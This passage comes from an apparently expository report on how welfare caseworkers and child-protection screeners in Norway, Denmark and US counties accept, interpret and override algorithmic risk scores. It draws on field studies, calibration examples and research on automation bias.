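The researchers also asked 13 people to rate how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of the 93 kinds of decision in these studies involved. They then tested whether they could predict when people would prefer AI from emotion and perceived capability, from logic and the need for personal treatment, or from logic and emotion. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, none of these pairs was a significant predictor. A simple divide between logical and emotional tasks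 therefore explains less than the divorce experiments might suggest.

Perceived capability mattered a great deal. One version of the analysis divided the decisions at the midpoint of each rating:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Positive numbers mean people preferred AI. People most strongly preferred humans for impersonal decisions where AI seemed less capable. By this logic, caseworkers would resist refund software that kept getting fares wrong, even though refunds are simple. They might accept software for a complicated pension calculation if they trusted it to apply the rules correctly and saw nothing personal to consider.

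The results also varied a lot within each group. Even in the group most favourable to AI, the researchers estimated that 80 percent of comparable new results would fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would show a preference for humans. The analysis includes Nagtegaal's experiments, so it is not a fully independent check on them. Many of the other studies concern consumers, patients or job applicants.

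Professionals may also disagree with the public about which decisions need personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task for which people tend to favour AI, but a caseworker deciding whether a client lied or misunderstood a form could reasonably consider that very personal. Schecter points out that loan decisions look suitable for an algorithm because they involve so many numbers, although they also require subjective judgement. Acceptance may therefore depend more on how easy a decision looks to check than on how easy it is to check.

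A better test would keep the caseworkers and the tool the same and make the cases harder in two ways. Some sickness benefit claims could involve more employers and overlapping dates, which make the calculation harder but leave one correct answer. Others could depend on whether a depressed client had good reason to miss an appointment. If caseworkers recorded a decision before and after seeing the tool's advice, researchers could see which kind of difficulty made them use the advice more. None of the experiments in the first table did this with caseworkers.

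### From willingness to conduct

In these studies, researchers recorded what public employees said, but measured reliance directly only in students or online participants. The best evidence about professionals therefore concerns acceptance, not reliance.

Acceptance still matters when staff can choose whether to open a tool, because those who dislike it will probably open it less often. An agency can also use staff members' answers to anticipate opposition to a planned system. But acceptance may matter less once the office makes the tool part of every case.

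Even within the same questionnaire, answers to questions that sound closely related can differ, as trust and willingness to go to court did in the divorce experiments. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that the preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. This is a reason not to treat survey answers as forecasts of use, though it doesn't prove that individuals fail to act on their opinions, because the two sets of studies mostly involved different people.

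*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people underestimate how often AI is used on simple tasks and overestimate its benefits there. If caseworkers also overestimate these benefits, they could welcome software for simple decisions because they expect it to save more time than it does.

The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from experiments with 76,142 consumers and found a mild average resistance to AI (0.21 standard deviations). They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often results from the way researchers study it. Their analysis covered consumers rather than caseworkers, but caseworkers' survey answers can also vary depending on whether the survey describes a tool as "artificial intelligence" or as a summary of the client's records.

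A survey usually asks about a tool in general, while a caseworker at work sees a particular recommendation. Her reaction may depend on whether she agrees with it, since Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Her survey answer may also depend on the kind of case she has in mind. If she says that software can handle travel refunds, she is probably picturing a client with a receipt and an obvious reason for the trip. She may feel differently about a client who panicked on the train and missed the interview.

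## How can a simple-looking decision hide a complex case?

A client who panicked on the train and missed an interview may appear in the file only as someone who missed an interview. The caseworker must decide whether to excuse the absence, and nothing on the screen shows that the decision is hard. This is hidden complexity, meaning complexity in one client's situation that the form, the record or the yes-or-no format of the decision does not show. The client may not have mentioned the panic, or may have told a caseworker who didn't write it down. The form may have no field for it. Even if everyone knows about it, the only possible answers may be "excused" and "not excused".

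Psychological difficulties are easy to miss in these ways. A depressed jobseeker and an unwilling one can have the same record of missed meetings and unsent applications. Someone with severe anxiety may have a degree, a steady work history and no diagnosis, and so look ready for a job.

### A decision that caseworkers called simple

At the Danish workshop run by Flügge and colleagues, caseworkers discussed an imaginary 40-year-old with two children, an education in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. The job centre had classed this client as "job-ready". After talking in groups, the caseworkers voted individually on what an algorithm could do in four decisions about the case.

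| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical documentation | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Begin an internship with a "soft start" | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move the client to a less demanding internship for health reasons | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Many participants saw requesting medical documentation as trivial and almost standardised. The request is mandatory for some groups of clients, so these participants reasoned that an algorithm could just as well send it. This was the only decision that more than one participant would hand over completely.

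The decision looked harder when caseworkers who specialised in job placement described real clients. One had recently first met a client in a psychiatric hospital, shortly before discharge. Her first step would be to get the medical record, but on reflection she was not sure this was always right. Doctors may still be working out a diagnosis, and it can be unclear, perhaps even to the client, how far the problems at work come from the illness. An automatic request might work well for a client with arthritis, but much less well in a case like this.

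Other caseworkers explained by telephone that a client may take the request as a sign of distrust or a show of power. That can damage a relationship the caseworker needs in order to help. So the caseworker has to decide both whether and when to ask, but the vote covered only whether to ask.

Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers themselves risk oversimplifying a decision when they think about it in the abstract. This is plausible, but only nine or ten of the people at the workshop had worked in a job centre, and one participant admitted not knowing the criteria for requesting a record. Some participants may have called the decision simple because they had never had to make it.

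### What clients leave out

About 15,000 people a month register as jobseekers with Nav, Norway's labour and welfare agency. The registration form includes a yes-or-no question about health problems that prevent them from seeking or holding a job, and another about other obstacles, such as language or family circumstances. Since 2018, a simple rule-based algorithm has sorted people by their answers and employment records. Anyone who answers "yes" to either question goes into a group that may need a lot of help. If they answer "no" to both, have completed schooling that is recognised, and have worked for at least six months in a row during the past year, the algorithm places them in a group expected to find work on their own.

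For *Navs profileringsverktøy og Nav-veiledernes behovsvurderinger*, Andresen and Volckmar-Eeg (2023) interviewed 55 caseworkers and managers, mostly at two offices in Oslo, and observed 26 of them assessing clients' needs. The researchers sat with caseworkers before and after client meetings but did not attend the meetings, so their evidence about what clients conceal comes from caseworkers.

One caseworker explained that many people take "health" to mean physical health, and that mental illness is taboo for many immigrants. The form is in Norwegian, so people who struggle with the language often ask relatives or acquaintances for help. A jobseeker might well be reluctant to admit to depression if a cousin is filling in the answers.

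Caseworkers also described clients who repeatedly failed to find or keep a job. The caseworkers learned only after several months that these clients had psychological problems, which the clients had never thought of as a health problem. Other clients turned out to have no fixed home, or to be caring for relatives in a way that ruled out certain jobs. These examples show that the form can miss serious difficulties, but not how often, and they include only cases that somebody eventually discovered.

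The form also makes some simple cases look complex. One client answered "yes" to the health question because of a cold. Another reported an obstacle to working, which turned out to be his training schedule as an aspiring professional boxer.

Nav offers a conversation to everybody who reports a problem, so a false "yes" will usually come out there, but a false "no" can make that conversation less likely. Since 2023, Nav has sent most people aged 30 to 59 in the self-reliant group to a national digital unit, which gives them only limited follow-up. Caseworkers worried that people with undetected problems could spend six months there without anyone talking to them. A client who hides depression when answering may therefore be less likely to talk to the person best placed to notice it.

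Caseworkers can misread the answers as well. One believed that the information about health problems came from documents in Nav's own systems, such as doctors' certificates, when it was only what the client had ticked. A caseworker who believes this will see a "no" as medical evidence that the client is well.

### Detective work that stays off the record

Nav caseworkers compared assessing a client to detective work. One said they had to gather bits of information from at least four computer systems. Caseworkers looked for warning signs, such as a string of short jobs or many sick notes with different diagnoses. No single sign proves much. Several short jobs could mean seasonal work, or that someone leaves whenever their anxiety becomes unbearable. Caseworkers therefore interpreted each clue in light of the others, for example by considering the client's education and experience when reading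 a doctor's certificate.

Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, argue from this fieldwork that discretion consists of many small judgements about how to interpret information, each of which contributes to the final decision. If they are right, software that collects and summarises that information may change how caseworkers use their discretion even if it never recommends anything. The project was fairly large for a study of this kind. Andresen and Nygaard (2026), in *Menneske og maskin*, report that the researchers did eight weeks of fieldwork in three offices and observed between 150 and 200 assessments.

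Caseworkers recorded very little of their reasoning in the files. One manager pointed to their own head and called it the hard drive where caseworkers save what they have learned. Others used a notepad, told a colleague or wrote in an informal chat. They said this was partly because clients can read their files, and caseworkers did not want to confront them with a description of their failures. Rules also prevented caseworkers from recording information about municipal services, such as social assistance, in the state's computer systems, even though money worries can make it hard for clients to concentrate on finding work.

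Some caseworkers also thought their own assessment would not count unless someone else had written it down, so they might ask a doctor for a written opinion on a client's mental health. One caseworker, referring a client to a programme, wrote only that the client was applying for jobs without getting interviews. The caseworker had many ideas about why but left them out, hoping the programme's staff would find the causes and report back.

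Caseworkers sometimes left hints instead. One caseworker had a client whose autistic child needed a great deal of care, but the caseworker did not want to describe the child as a burden. The caseworker thought it acceptable to note that the client cared for the child alone and slept little at night. An experienced colleague would probably realise what this meant for shift work. A model that uses only fixed fields, such as age and number of children, would not have this information.

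The Danish caseworkers were somewhat more willing to write such things down. Flügge and colleagues observed six meetings between caseworkers and clients and found that caseworkers relied heavily on their colleagues' notes, which could include a warning that a client was depressed or easily became aggressive. Caseworkers write these notes partly for whoever takes over. One caseworker at the workshop feared that staff would consult each other less if software supplied the advice they usually got from colleagues. Staff could then lose one of the main ways they pass on unwritten knowledge.

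When nobody passes on the reasoning behind a decision, the next caseworker starts again. Andresen and Volckmar-Eeg came across many clients whose needs Nav had assessed repeatedly because no single place held the earlier reasoning. Andresen and Nygaard add that the missing reasoning limits what developers can learn from old cases. A model trained on the files can learn which decisions caseworkers made, but often not why. Andresen and Nygaard's research prototype for Nav flags gaps in a client's file.

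### Two categories for everyone

Sometimes caseworkers know that a case is complex but have nowhere to record it. For *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed seven caseworkers at a job centre in Denmark's capital region during four weeks spread over seven months. The law divided people on cash benefits into two main categories. Clients were "ready to work" if they could take a full-time job within three months. Those with problems beyond unemployment were "ready for activation measures", such as training or a test of their ability to work.

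To put someone in the second category, a caseworker needed documentation, such as medical records. Getting it could take more time than the caseworker had, and some clients refused an examination or never turned up for it. A person too depressed to see a doctor could therefore remain "ready to work". One caseworker had a "ready to work" client who had not worked for eight years. The caseworker was sure that something was wrong but could not move him to the second category without the paperwork.

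The caseworkers made up for this with their own labels. They divided both categories into "light" and "heavy" clients, and had a separate label for people who were only waiting for documents before they could change category. These labels had practical effects. For example, a caseworker who ran a job skills course invited only the clients she considered closest to being ready for work.

Petersen and colleagues describe a "heavy" client, whom they call Lene, who struggled just to get up in the morning. She was officially ready to work, so the law required her to apply for at least two jobs a week. Her caseworker told her to apply for two in a fortnight and did not report her to the team that imposes sanctions, although the rules did not allow this. Anyone reading only the official category and the list of sanctions would see an ordinary client following the rules. A model trained on that data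 could predict that people like Lene will cope well with the requirements.

The caseworkers had good reasons for refusing to write their labels down. Clients had a right to read their files, outsiders might misunderstand the words, and a label could stay with someone whose behaviour had since changed. But the labels included "the lazy" and "the psychopaths", so what caseworkers leave out of the record is partly insight and partly prejudice. An agency that made them record everything would put the prejudice into its model along with the insight.

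Computer scientists on the same research project ran into the gaps in the centre's data when they tried to use it to predict long-term unemployment. The most common recorded reason for a client leaving a category was "other" or "change to another category". From this they could learn little about whether the client had found a job, which was the outcome they needed.

### Should someone on sick leave come to a meeting?

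Nav also worked on a machine-learning tool for people on sick leave. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *NAV* describes the plan to predict who would still need follow-up two months later. The prediction would help a caseworker decide whether to call a meeting about the person's return to work. Nav suspected it held too many of these meetings, which take up the time of the employer, the doctor, the caseworker and the person on leave.

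The answer is yes or no, but the forecast covers only part of what the caseworker needs to know. Suppose the model correctly predicts how much longer each of three people will be on leave:

| Person | Forecast | What the caseworker might learn by phone | Would a meeting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two more months | Recovering from a knee operation, with an agreed date of return | Probably not |
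| B | Two more months | Depressed, partly because of bullying by a manager | Perhaps, but not with that manager present |
| C | Two more weeks | Has panic attacks at work and dreads going back | Probably, to prevent another absence |

A and B have the same forecast but need different things, and the person with the shortest forecast would benefit from a meeting. Adding the diagnosis to the model's data would separate A from B but would not reveal the bullying. To choose well, the caseworker has to know what is keeping the person away from work, what the employer could change, and whether the person can safely discuss it in front of the employer.

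Recording a decision as a simple yes or no also loses the reason for it. The caseworker might record "no meeting" for A because there was nothing to discuss, and for someone else because they were too ill to attend. If developers later trained a model to imitate caseworkers' decisions, the two cases would count as the same answer.

The Authority concluded that Nav had a legal basis for using such a tool to support decisions about individuals. It was unsure whether Nav could also legally use personal information to develop the algorithm, and said that Nav would need a clear and explicit basis in legislation to develop the model further. The obstacle it identified was this legal doubt rather than opposition from caseworkers.

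The University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence should help people, not replace them* describes Stefan Schmager's interviews with 19 Nav caseworkers about AI in sick-leave follow-up. Most were positive, hoping that AI would take over routine tasks and help them set priorities, leaving more time for people who could not manage alone. But someone first has to identify those people, and C, with two weeks of leave left, would probably be classed as routine.

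The Authority also thought that caseworkers would need to understand how the model worked in order to judge its predictions independently. An explanation would have to cover the factors behind a forecast and also the things the model had no data on, such as conflict at work, so that caseworkers could ask about them.

### Right on average, wrong for ten people

A prediction can be misleading for some people even when the model has no technical fault. Suppose 100 jobseekers have identical records, with the same age, education, work history and answers on the form. Ten have a condition they have not disclosed, such as severe anxiety, and an 80 percent risk of long-term unemployment. The other 90 have a risk of 13.3 percent. The average risk is

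$$\frac{10 \times 0.80 + 90 \times 0.133}{100} \approx \frac{8 + 12}{100} = 0.20$$

The tool gives each of the 100 people a risk score of 20 percent, and about 20 of them become long-term unemployed. The tool is then well calibrated, which means the outcome happens about as often as its scores imply.

Yet nobody in the group has a risk of 20 percent. The risk is 80 percent for the ten people with the condition and about 13 percent for the other 90. If the office reserves extra help for people with scores above 50 percent, none of the 100 will get any, although eight of the ten with the condition are expected to be out of work for a long time.

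A more sophisticated model would not solve this, because any model that scores identical records the same way must give all 100 people the same score. Data on another million jobseekers would only make the 20 percent estimate more precise.

An ordinary audit would probably miss the problem too. The auditor could check whether the scores are equally well calibrated for men and women, because the record includes sex. The same check for severe anxiety would require knowing who has it, and the record doesn't include that.

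A caseworker may find this out by talking to the client. If one of the ten explains that she has panic attacks whenever she has to meet strangers, the caseworker has good reason to treat her risk as 80 percent instead of 20. Overriding the tool would be sensible, even though its score was correct for the group. Learning that a client has no such condition lowers the estimate to 13.3 percent.

### Caseworkers miss things too

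But a caseworker may not find the right ten people. She can miss a condition that a client hides well, or suspect one in a client who is just shy. Suppose she suspects a condition in 15 of the 100 jobseekers and is right about six of them.

| | People | People with the condition | Expected long-term unemployed | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She suspects a condition | 15 | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| She does not | 85 | 4 | 14 | 16.5% |

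Her suspicions are useful, because the people she picks out have twice the average risk. But her suspicions are less reliable than she may think. If she assumes that all 15 have a risk of 80 percent, her estimate is twice their actual average risk. She also misses four people who have the condition.

Her suspicions could also be worthless. If she suspected the condition in three of the ten people who had it and 27 of the 90 who didn't, she would be suspecting 30 percent of each group. Those 30 people would have an average risk of 20 percent, the same as the tool's score. She might still remember the three she got right and conclude that she was good at spotting anxiety. A caseworker's private information therefore improves the prediction only if she suspects a condition more often in people who have it than in people who don't. Even then, acting on that information might not leave clients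 better off.

Nav's *Profilering av arbeidssøkere* (2025) compares its caseworkers' judgements with what later happened to clients, using about 61,000 registrations by people aged 30 to 59. It counts people as in stable work if they earned roughly a full-time wage for most of the following year, or for most of its second half. It counts them as without work if they earned very little or nothing in at least ten of the 12 months.

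| | Algorithm | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as able to find work alone | 38% | 60% |
| Rated this way and later in stable work | 18% | 27% |
| Rated this way and later without work | 8% | 16% |

Caseworkers gave a self-reliant rating to twice as many people who ended up without work as the algorithm did. This is partly because caseworkers used the rating more often, but about 27 percent of the people they rated as self-reliant also ended up without work, compared with about 21 percent of those the algorithm rated that way. One might have expected caseworkers to do better, because they could draw on far more information than the algorithm's few questions and employment data.

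Caseworkers also rarely disagreed with the algorithm about clients who had reported no problems. They gave the same rating to 95 percent of the people the algorithm rated self-reliant. More than half of the people the algorithm put in that group were not in stable work a year later. If many of these clients had hidden difficulties, caseworkers seldom acted on those difficulties in the first assessment.

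Nav warns against using these figures to judge how well the algorithm or the caseworkers did, since neither was trying to predict this outcome. People can also fail to find stable work because their trade has few jobs or they prefer seasonal work, so the figures do not show how many had an undetected psychological problem.

A caseworker's rating also doesn't always show what the caseworker knew. A caseworker on one of Nav's youth teams told Andresen and Volckmar-Eeg that the team often avoided the category for clients who needed the most help, because using it meant writing a long assessment of the client's ability to work. When time was short, they preferred to meet with the young people instead. If caseworkers with older clients did the same, some of the apparent mistakes in Nav's comparison were cases where the caseworker had noticed the client's difficulties but left them out of the rating.

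## When do child protection workers follow a risk score?

Few offices record what a caseworker would have decided without a risk score. In Douglas County, Colorado, however, screening teams discussed each report about a child and reached a provisional decision before opening the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of these discussions and found that the score rarely changed the decision.

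The county videotaped 52 meetings, and the researchers obtained usable recordings of 41, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, so only some discussions include one. The researchers timed each stage of the discussions, grouped caseworkers' remarks into themes, and tested whether scores and decisions were associated.

The tool used 460 pieces of information, mostly about the family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits, to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years. It used nothing from the new report. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report on average. They finished in under five when the family had no history and the allegation was clearly too minor to act on, but few reports were that easy. Callers left out key details, parents in custody disputes made claims that were hard to check, and long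 family histories were hard to relate to the new allegation.

### Extreme scores and middling ones

When the score matched their provisional decision, caseworkers noted this and moved on. The researchers never heard anyone criticise a score that matched the team's view. This resembles selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes.

Middle scores frustrated the teams. One team could not decide whether the evidence in an especially complex report justified an investigation, and the score of 8 did not help. A caseworker discussing a different report called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middle scores "useless".

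The teams had partly misread the scale. The screen also showed the predicted placement rate for each score, but they discussed only the score. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of placement, so a score of 8 meant low risk. Even children with the highest score, 20, had only a 35 percent chance of placement.

When a score differed from the team's judgment, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the score. They thought it gave too much weight to old records or to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking, or left out context. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns. In another case, a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. A caseworker was right that the tool did not account for the injury, but guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's criminal record.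 The tool did not use parents' criminal records either, so the caseworker's explanation was partly wrong.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to dismiss a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After a score of 16 appeared, a caseworker argued that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had dismissed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed investigating both reports together.

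Both changes led to more intervention. A caseworker who wrongly dismisses a report may leave a child in danger, so a high score may be harder to ignore than a low one. There were only two changes, but teams saw a score for fewer than 207 reports.

The statistical test found no significant association between scores and decisions. Each additional point changed the log-odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04. For a ten-point difference, that multiplies the odds by

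$$e^{10 \times (-0.02)} \approx 0.82$$

with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.37 to 1.8. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. The transcripts are better evidence of influence, because they show what the team thought before the score appeared.

Eiermann and colleagues found no overt resistance to the tool. Caseworkers opened the score as instructed and did not seem to regard it as a threat to their authority. But the recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, before the pandemic moved the meetings online. The county has since updated the tool, and caseworkers with years of practice may use it differently.

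### How the Allegheny tool produces a score

Allegheny County has used its tool for longer, and researchers have studied it more. Its developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 pieces of information available for each, according to the county's Department of Human Services. The information covered a family's child welfare history, criminal justice records, behavioural health records, use of public welfare and demographics.

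The first version made two predictions for each child: whether someone would report the child again, and whether the child would be placed outside the home. It converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest one for anyone in the report:

$$S = \max_i \, \max(R_i, P_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the re-referral score for child $i$ and $P_i$ is the placement score. If one child scores 15 for re-referral and 11 for placement, and a sibling scores 9 and 17, the screener sees 17.

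If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still dismiss it with a supervisor's approval. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, more accurately describe such reports as "defaulted" to an investigation. A re-referral score of 19 did not trigger the rule, so two reports showing the same score could require different procedures.

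The county later dropped the re-referral prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, separated parents who keep reporting each other generate many referrals even if neither endangers the child. In 2018 the county also removed public welfare records from the model and added the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or a physical altercation, but the model still doesn't use the details of the allegation.

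Allegheny County has since replaced the original approval rule with the high-risk and low-risk defaults. Screeners see a number or a label, but not the reasons for it. The county presents the tool on its website as part of current practice and has advised other places considering one. By 2024, Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties also used decision aids. Most research on how Allegheny's screeners respond to scores dates from 2016 to 2022, so it describes earlier versions of the tool and its rules.

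### When the screen showed the wrong score

Soon after the launch, a technical fault let researchers see what screeners did with incorrect scores. Some database queries returned zeros instead of the real values, so the software could treat a family with earlier child welfare cases as if it had none. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one, but sometimes differed a lot.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate. After the risk score's launch, screeners investigated 66 percent of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent when the mark was an error.

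The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that the screeners had good reason. After investigating, the county provided services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. The investigators had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

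Screeners may not have noticed the errors. They could still read the original records and had heard the caller's account, and a screener who relied on those and barely looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern.

The fault also did not affect reports at random. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could partly predict from a report's characteristics how wrong its score would be. They also found that, among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct, after allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. This suggests that the reports with scores that were too low were also more serious in ways that even the correct score missed, because screeners who had only seen through the error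 would have treated the two groups alike.

Screeners gave the tool some weight. After it launched, they investigated 71 percent of the reports that qualified as mandatory, up from 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified before. They still investigated about 45 percent of all reports, so the tool seems to have changed which families the county investigated more than how many.

Most of that change may have come from the approval rule. After Fogliato and colleagues accounted for the mandatory mark, scores and decisions were no more closely related on average than before anyone could see a score. The mark was associated with roughly three times the odds of an investigation, compared with the period before the launch. Their further checks suggest that the score may also have had some influence when it was high.

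The same paper found a hint of automation bias when the screen wrongly marked a report as mandatory. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these reports, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such reports, so chance could explain the differences. Even if the differences were real, screeners may have followed the tool to avoid asking a supervisor for approval, rather than because they trusted it too much.

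### New screeners and experienced ones

Screeners who had worked without the tool knew how to navigate the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might have helped them cope with the incorrect scores, and asked whether people hired later would do as well.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that the decisions of less experienced screeners matched the scores more closely than those of senior screeners who had done the job before the tool was introduced. Newer staff may have relied on the scores more, but senior screeners were also far more likely to investigate, even after the researchers adjusted for the score and other features of the case.

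A general tendency to investigate can reduce a screener's agreement with the tool, even if the screener never looks at the score. Suppose a new screener and a senior one each receive 100 low-scoring reports and decide without seeing the scores. If the new screener investigates 20 and the senior one investigates 40, the new screener agrees with the tool 80 times and the senior one 60 times. The senior screener might be overcautious, or might recognise dangers that the new one misses.

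Cheng and Chouldechova conclude that agencies with high staff turnover should find ways to preserve experienced workers' knowledge. This seems sensible even if newer staff don't rely on the tool more, because an office may lose its best protection against technical faults when the last workers who can judge a report without a score retire.

### Why screeners followed or overrode the score

The records of decisions don't contain the screeners' reasons. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. They observed seven recommendations and 14 decisions by supervisors that involved the tool, so their evidence is largely what workers told them. They identified four influences on how much workers relied on the tool: context that the tool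 lacked, workers' beliefs about the tool, pressure from the organisation, and a mismatch between the tool's prediction and the workers' aims.

Context often gave workers a specific reason to override a score. In one case, a child's father seemed to account for a high score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a visiting relative. The screener also had to consider why someone was calling. A string of reports could mean that a child was in danger or that the parents were fighting over custody.

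Workers' beliefs about the tool also mattered. The county withheld details of the model because it feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted, so workers experimented. They guessed scores before looking, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. From this they correctly learned that repeated referrals tended to raise the score. Many also believed that listing more people raised it. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model gave the number of children a negative weight.

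A screener who wrongly attributes a high score to the size of the family may dismiss a warning that came from something more serious. Workers also had reasons to doubt the scores apart from their theories about the model. A supervisor once saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs.

Organisational pressure could make workers follow scores they disagreed with. Managers held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory protocol, and some workers feared going over an unstated limit. Overrides also required a written explanation, which many found tedious. Workers who used the explanation to criticise a score said the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Investigators, however, complained about needless cases, which put pressure on workers to override scores. One supervisor dismissed a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid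 adding to the investigators' workload.

The observations also show why researchers shouldn't rely only on interviews. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but then switched one from dismissal to investigation while a researcher was watching. The score was high but below the mandatory threshold, yet the screener said, "I have to recommend it".

The tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while screeners mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. A supervisor gave the example of a truant teenager whose family had a long record with public services. The score could be high even though missing school did not put the teenager in immediate danger. One screener also objected that the county's involvement could itself make removal more likely, since only the county could remove a child.

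Some workers thought a longer-term prediction could complement their focus on immediate safety, but they didn't know how to combine the two. A child may seem safe tonight but have a high risk of removal within two years, and the score alone doesn't show what to do about that risk.

### Combining the score with judgement

Thea Snow's interviews with front-line workers, published in 2021 as *From Satisficing to Artificing*, suggest that this mixed use is common. Snow found that workers most often combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement. They ignored the tools less often and rarely deferred to them.

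But workers who say they combine the score with other information may use it very differently. One may let the score decide every doubtful case, while another reads it out of duty and never changes her mind. The Douglas County teams considered the score but almost always kept their original decision.

Workers may also treat algorithms differently at later stages of a case. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) carried out an ethnography at a Wisconsin child welfare agency that used algorithms at several points after the first call. They could not observe the hotline, because the state handled that step before passing cases to the agency. They focused on two other tools, one for assessing children's needs and strengths and one based on an approach to childhood trauma.

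A hotline score mostly comes from existing records, so a screener can compare it with new information from the caller. But an assessment tool calculates its score from the caseworker's own answers, so the score already contains some of her judgement. She may agree with it because she chose the answers, and an outsider who counts agreements could mistake this for trust in the algorithm.

### Does the complexity of the case explain the pattern?

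Several findings suggest that caseworkers follow the score more when a report is hard to judge, contrary to the view that they resist algorithms in complex cases. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that the score helped when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also cites research in Colorado in which staff relied on the algorithm less when they had better information from other sources. This suggests that workers rely on it more when their information is poor, and missing information is one of the things that make a case complex.

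The score's position on the scale seems to matter too. Allegheny's workers generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, just as the Douglas County teams disregarded the middle. The evidence from both counties suggests roughly this pattern:

| | Very high or very low score | Middle score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear report | Confirms the decision, or workers override it | Makes little difference |
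| Ambiguous report | Occasionally tips the decision | Workers find it unhelpful |

Complexity alone can't explain the difference between the two columns. Workers may dismiss the tool in complex cases because a middle score doesn't favour either decision. A researcher who looked only at ambiguous reports with middle scores might conclude instead that workers distrusted the tool.

Ignoring a middle score can be sensible. Suppose that 10 percent of all reported children are later removed, and that the rate is also 10 percent among children with a score of 12. Learning that a child has a 12 then gives no reason to change the estimate. If the rate is 35 percent among children with a 20, that score multiplies the odds of removal by

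$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.10/0.90} \approx 4.8$$

If a high score were entirely new information, a team that had put the risk at 20 percent would raise its estimate to about 55 percent. But in Douglas County, the team had just read the family's child welfare history, and the tool drew on much of the same history, so a high score should change the estimate much less. This may partly explain why only two decisions changed.

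More recent evidence makes the role of extreme scores less certain. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States where screening teams could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. The dashboard also showed a colour and one of five categories, from "very low" to "very high". In the main regressions, the share of low- and medium-risk reports investigated was about 9 to 15 percentage points lower when teams could see the score. There was no clear difference for very low-risk reports or for those in the two highest categories.

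The effects were not largest at the highest and lowest scores, as would be expected if only extreme scores influenced workers. Perhaps teams had little to change in how they handled very low-risk reports, while a lower score reassured them about more doubtful ones. But this is a working paper, and its account of the method is inconsistent. It describes comparing morning and afternoon sessions before and after the launch, but also explains that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. The effects also faded over time, even though teams seemed to open the tool more often.

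Haim and Vaithianathan also compared reports just below and just above the boundaries between categories. Investigations became more common at the boundary between "high" and "very high", where the colour changes from orange to red. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, although reports just inside "low" were unexpectedly investigated less often than those just inside "very low". The underlying risk is nearly the same on both sides of a boundary, so the jump at red may reflect the label more than the prediction.

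In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's permission to go against the highest scores, which were labeled "mandatory". A screener who followed a score of 19 may have been responding to the strong prediction, to the label, or to the trouble of getting permission. Douglas County had no such rule, and its highest scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The counties differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a very high score has more effect when an office attaches a consequence to it.

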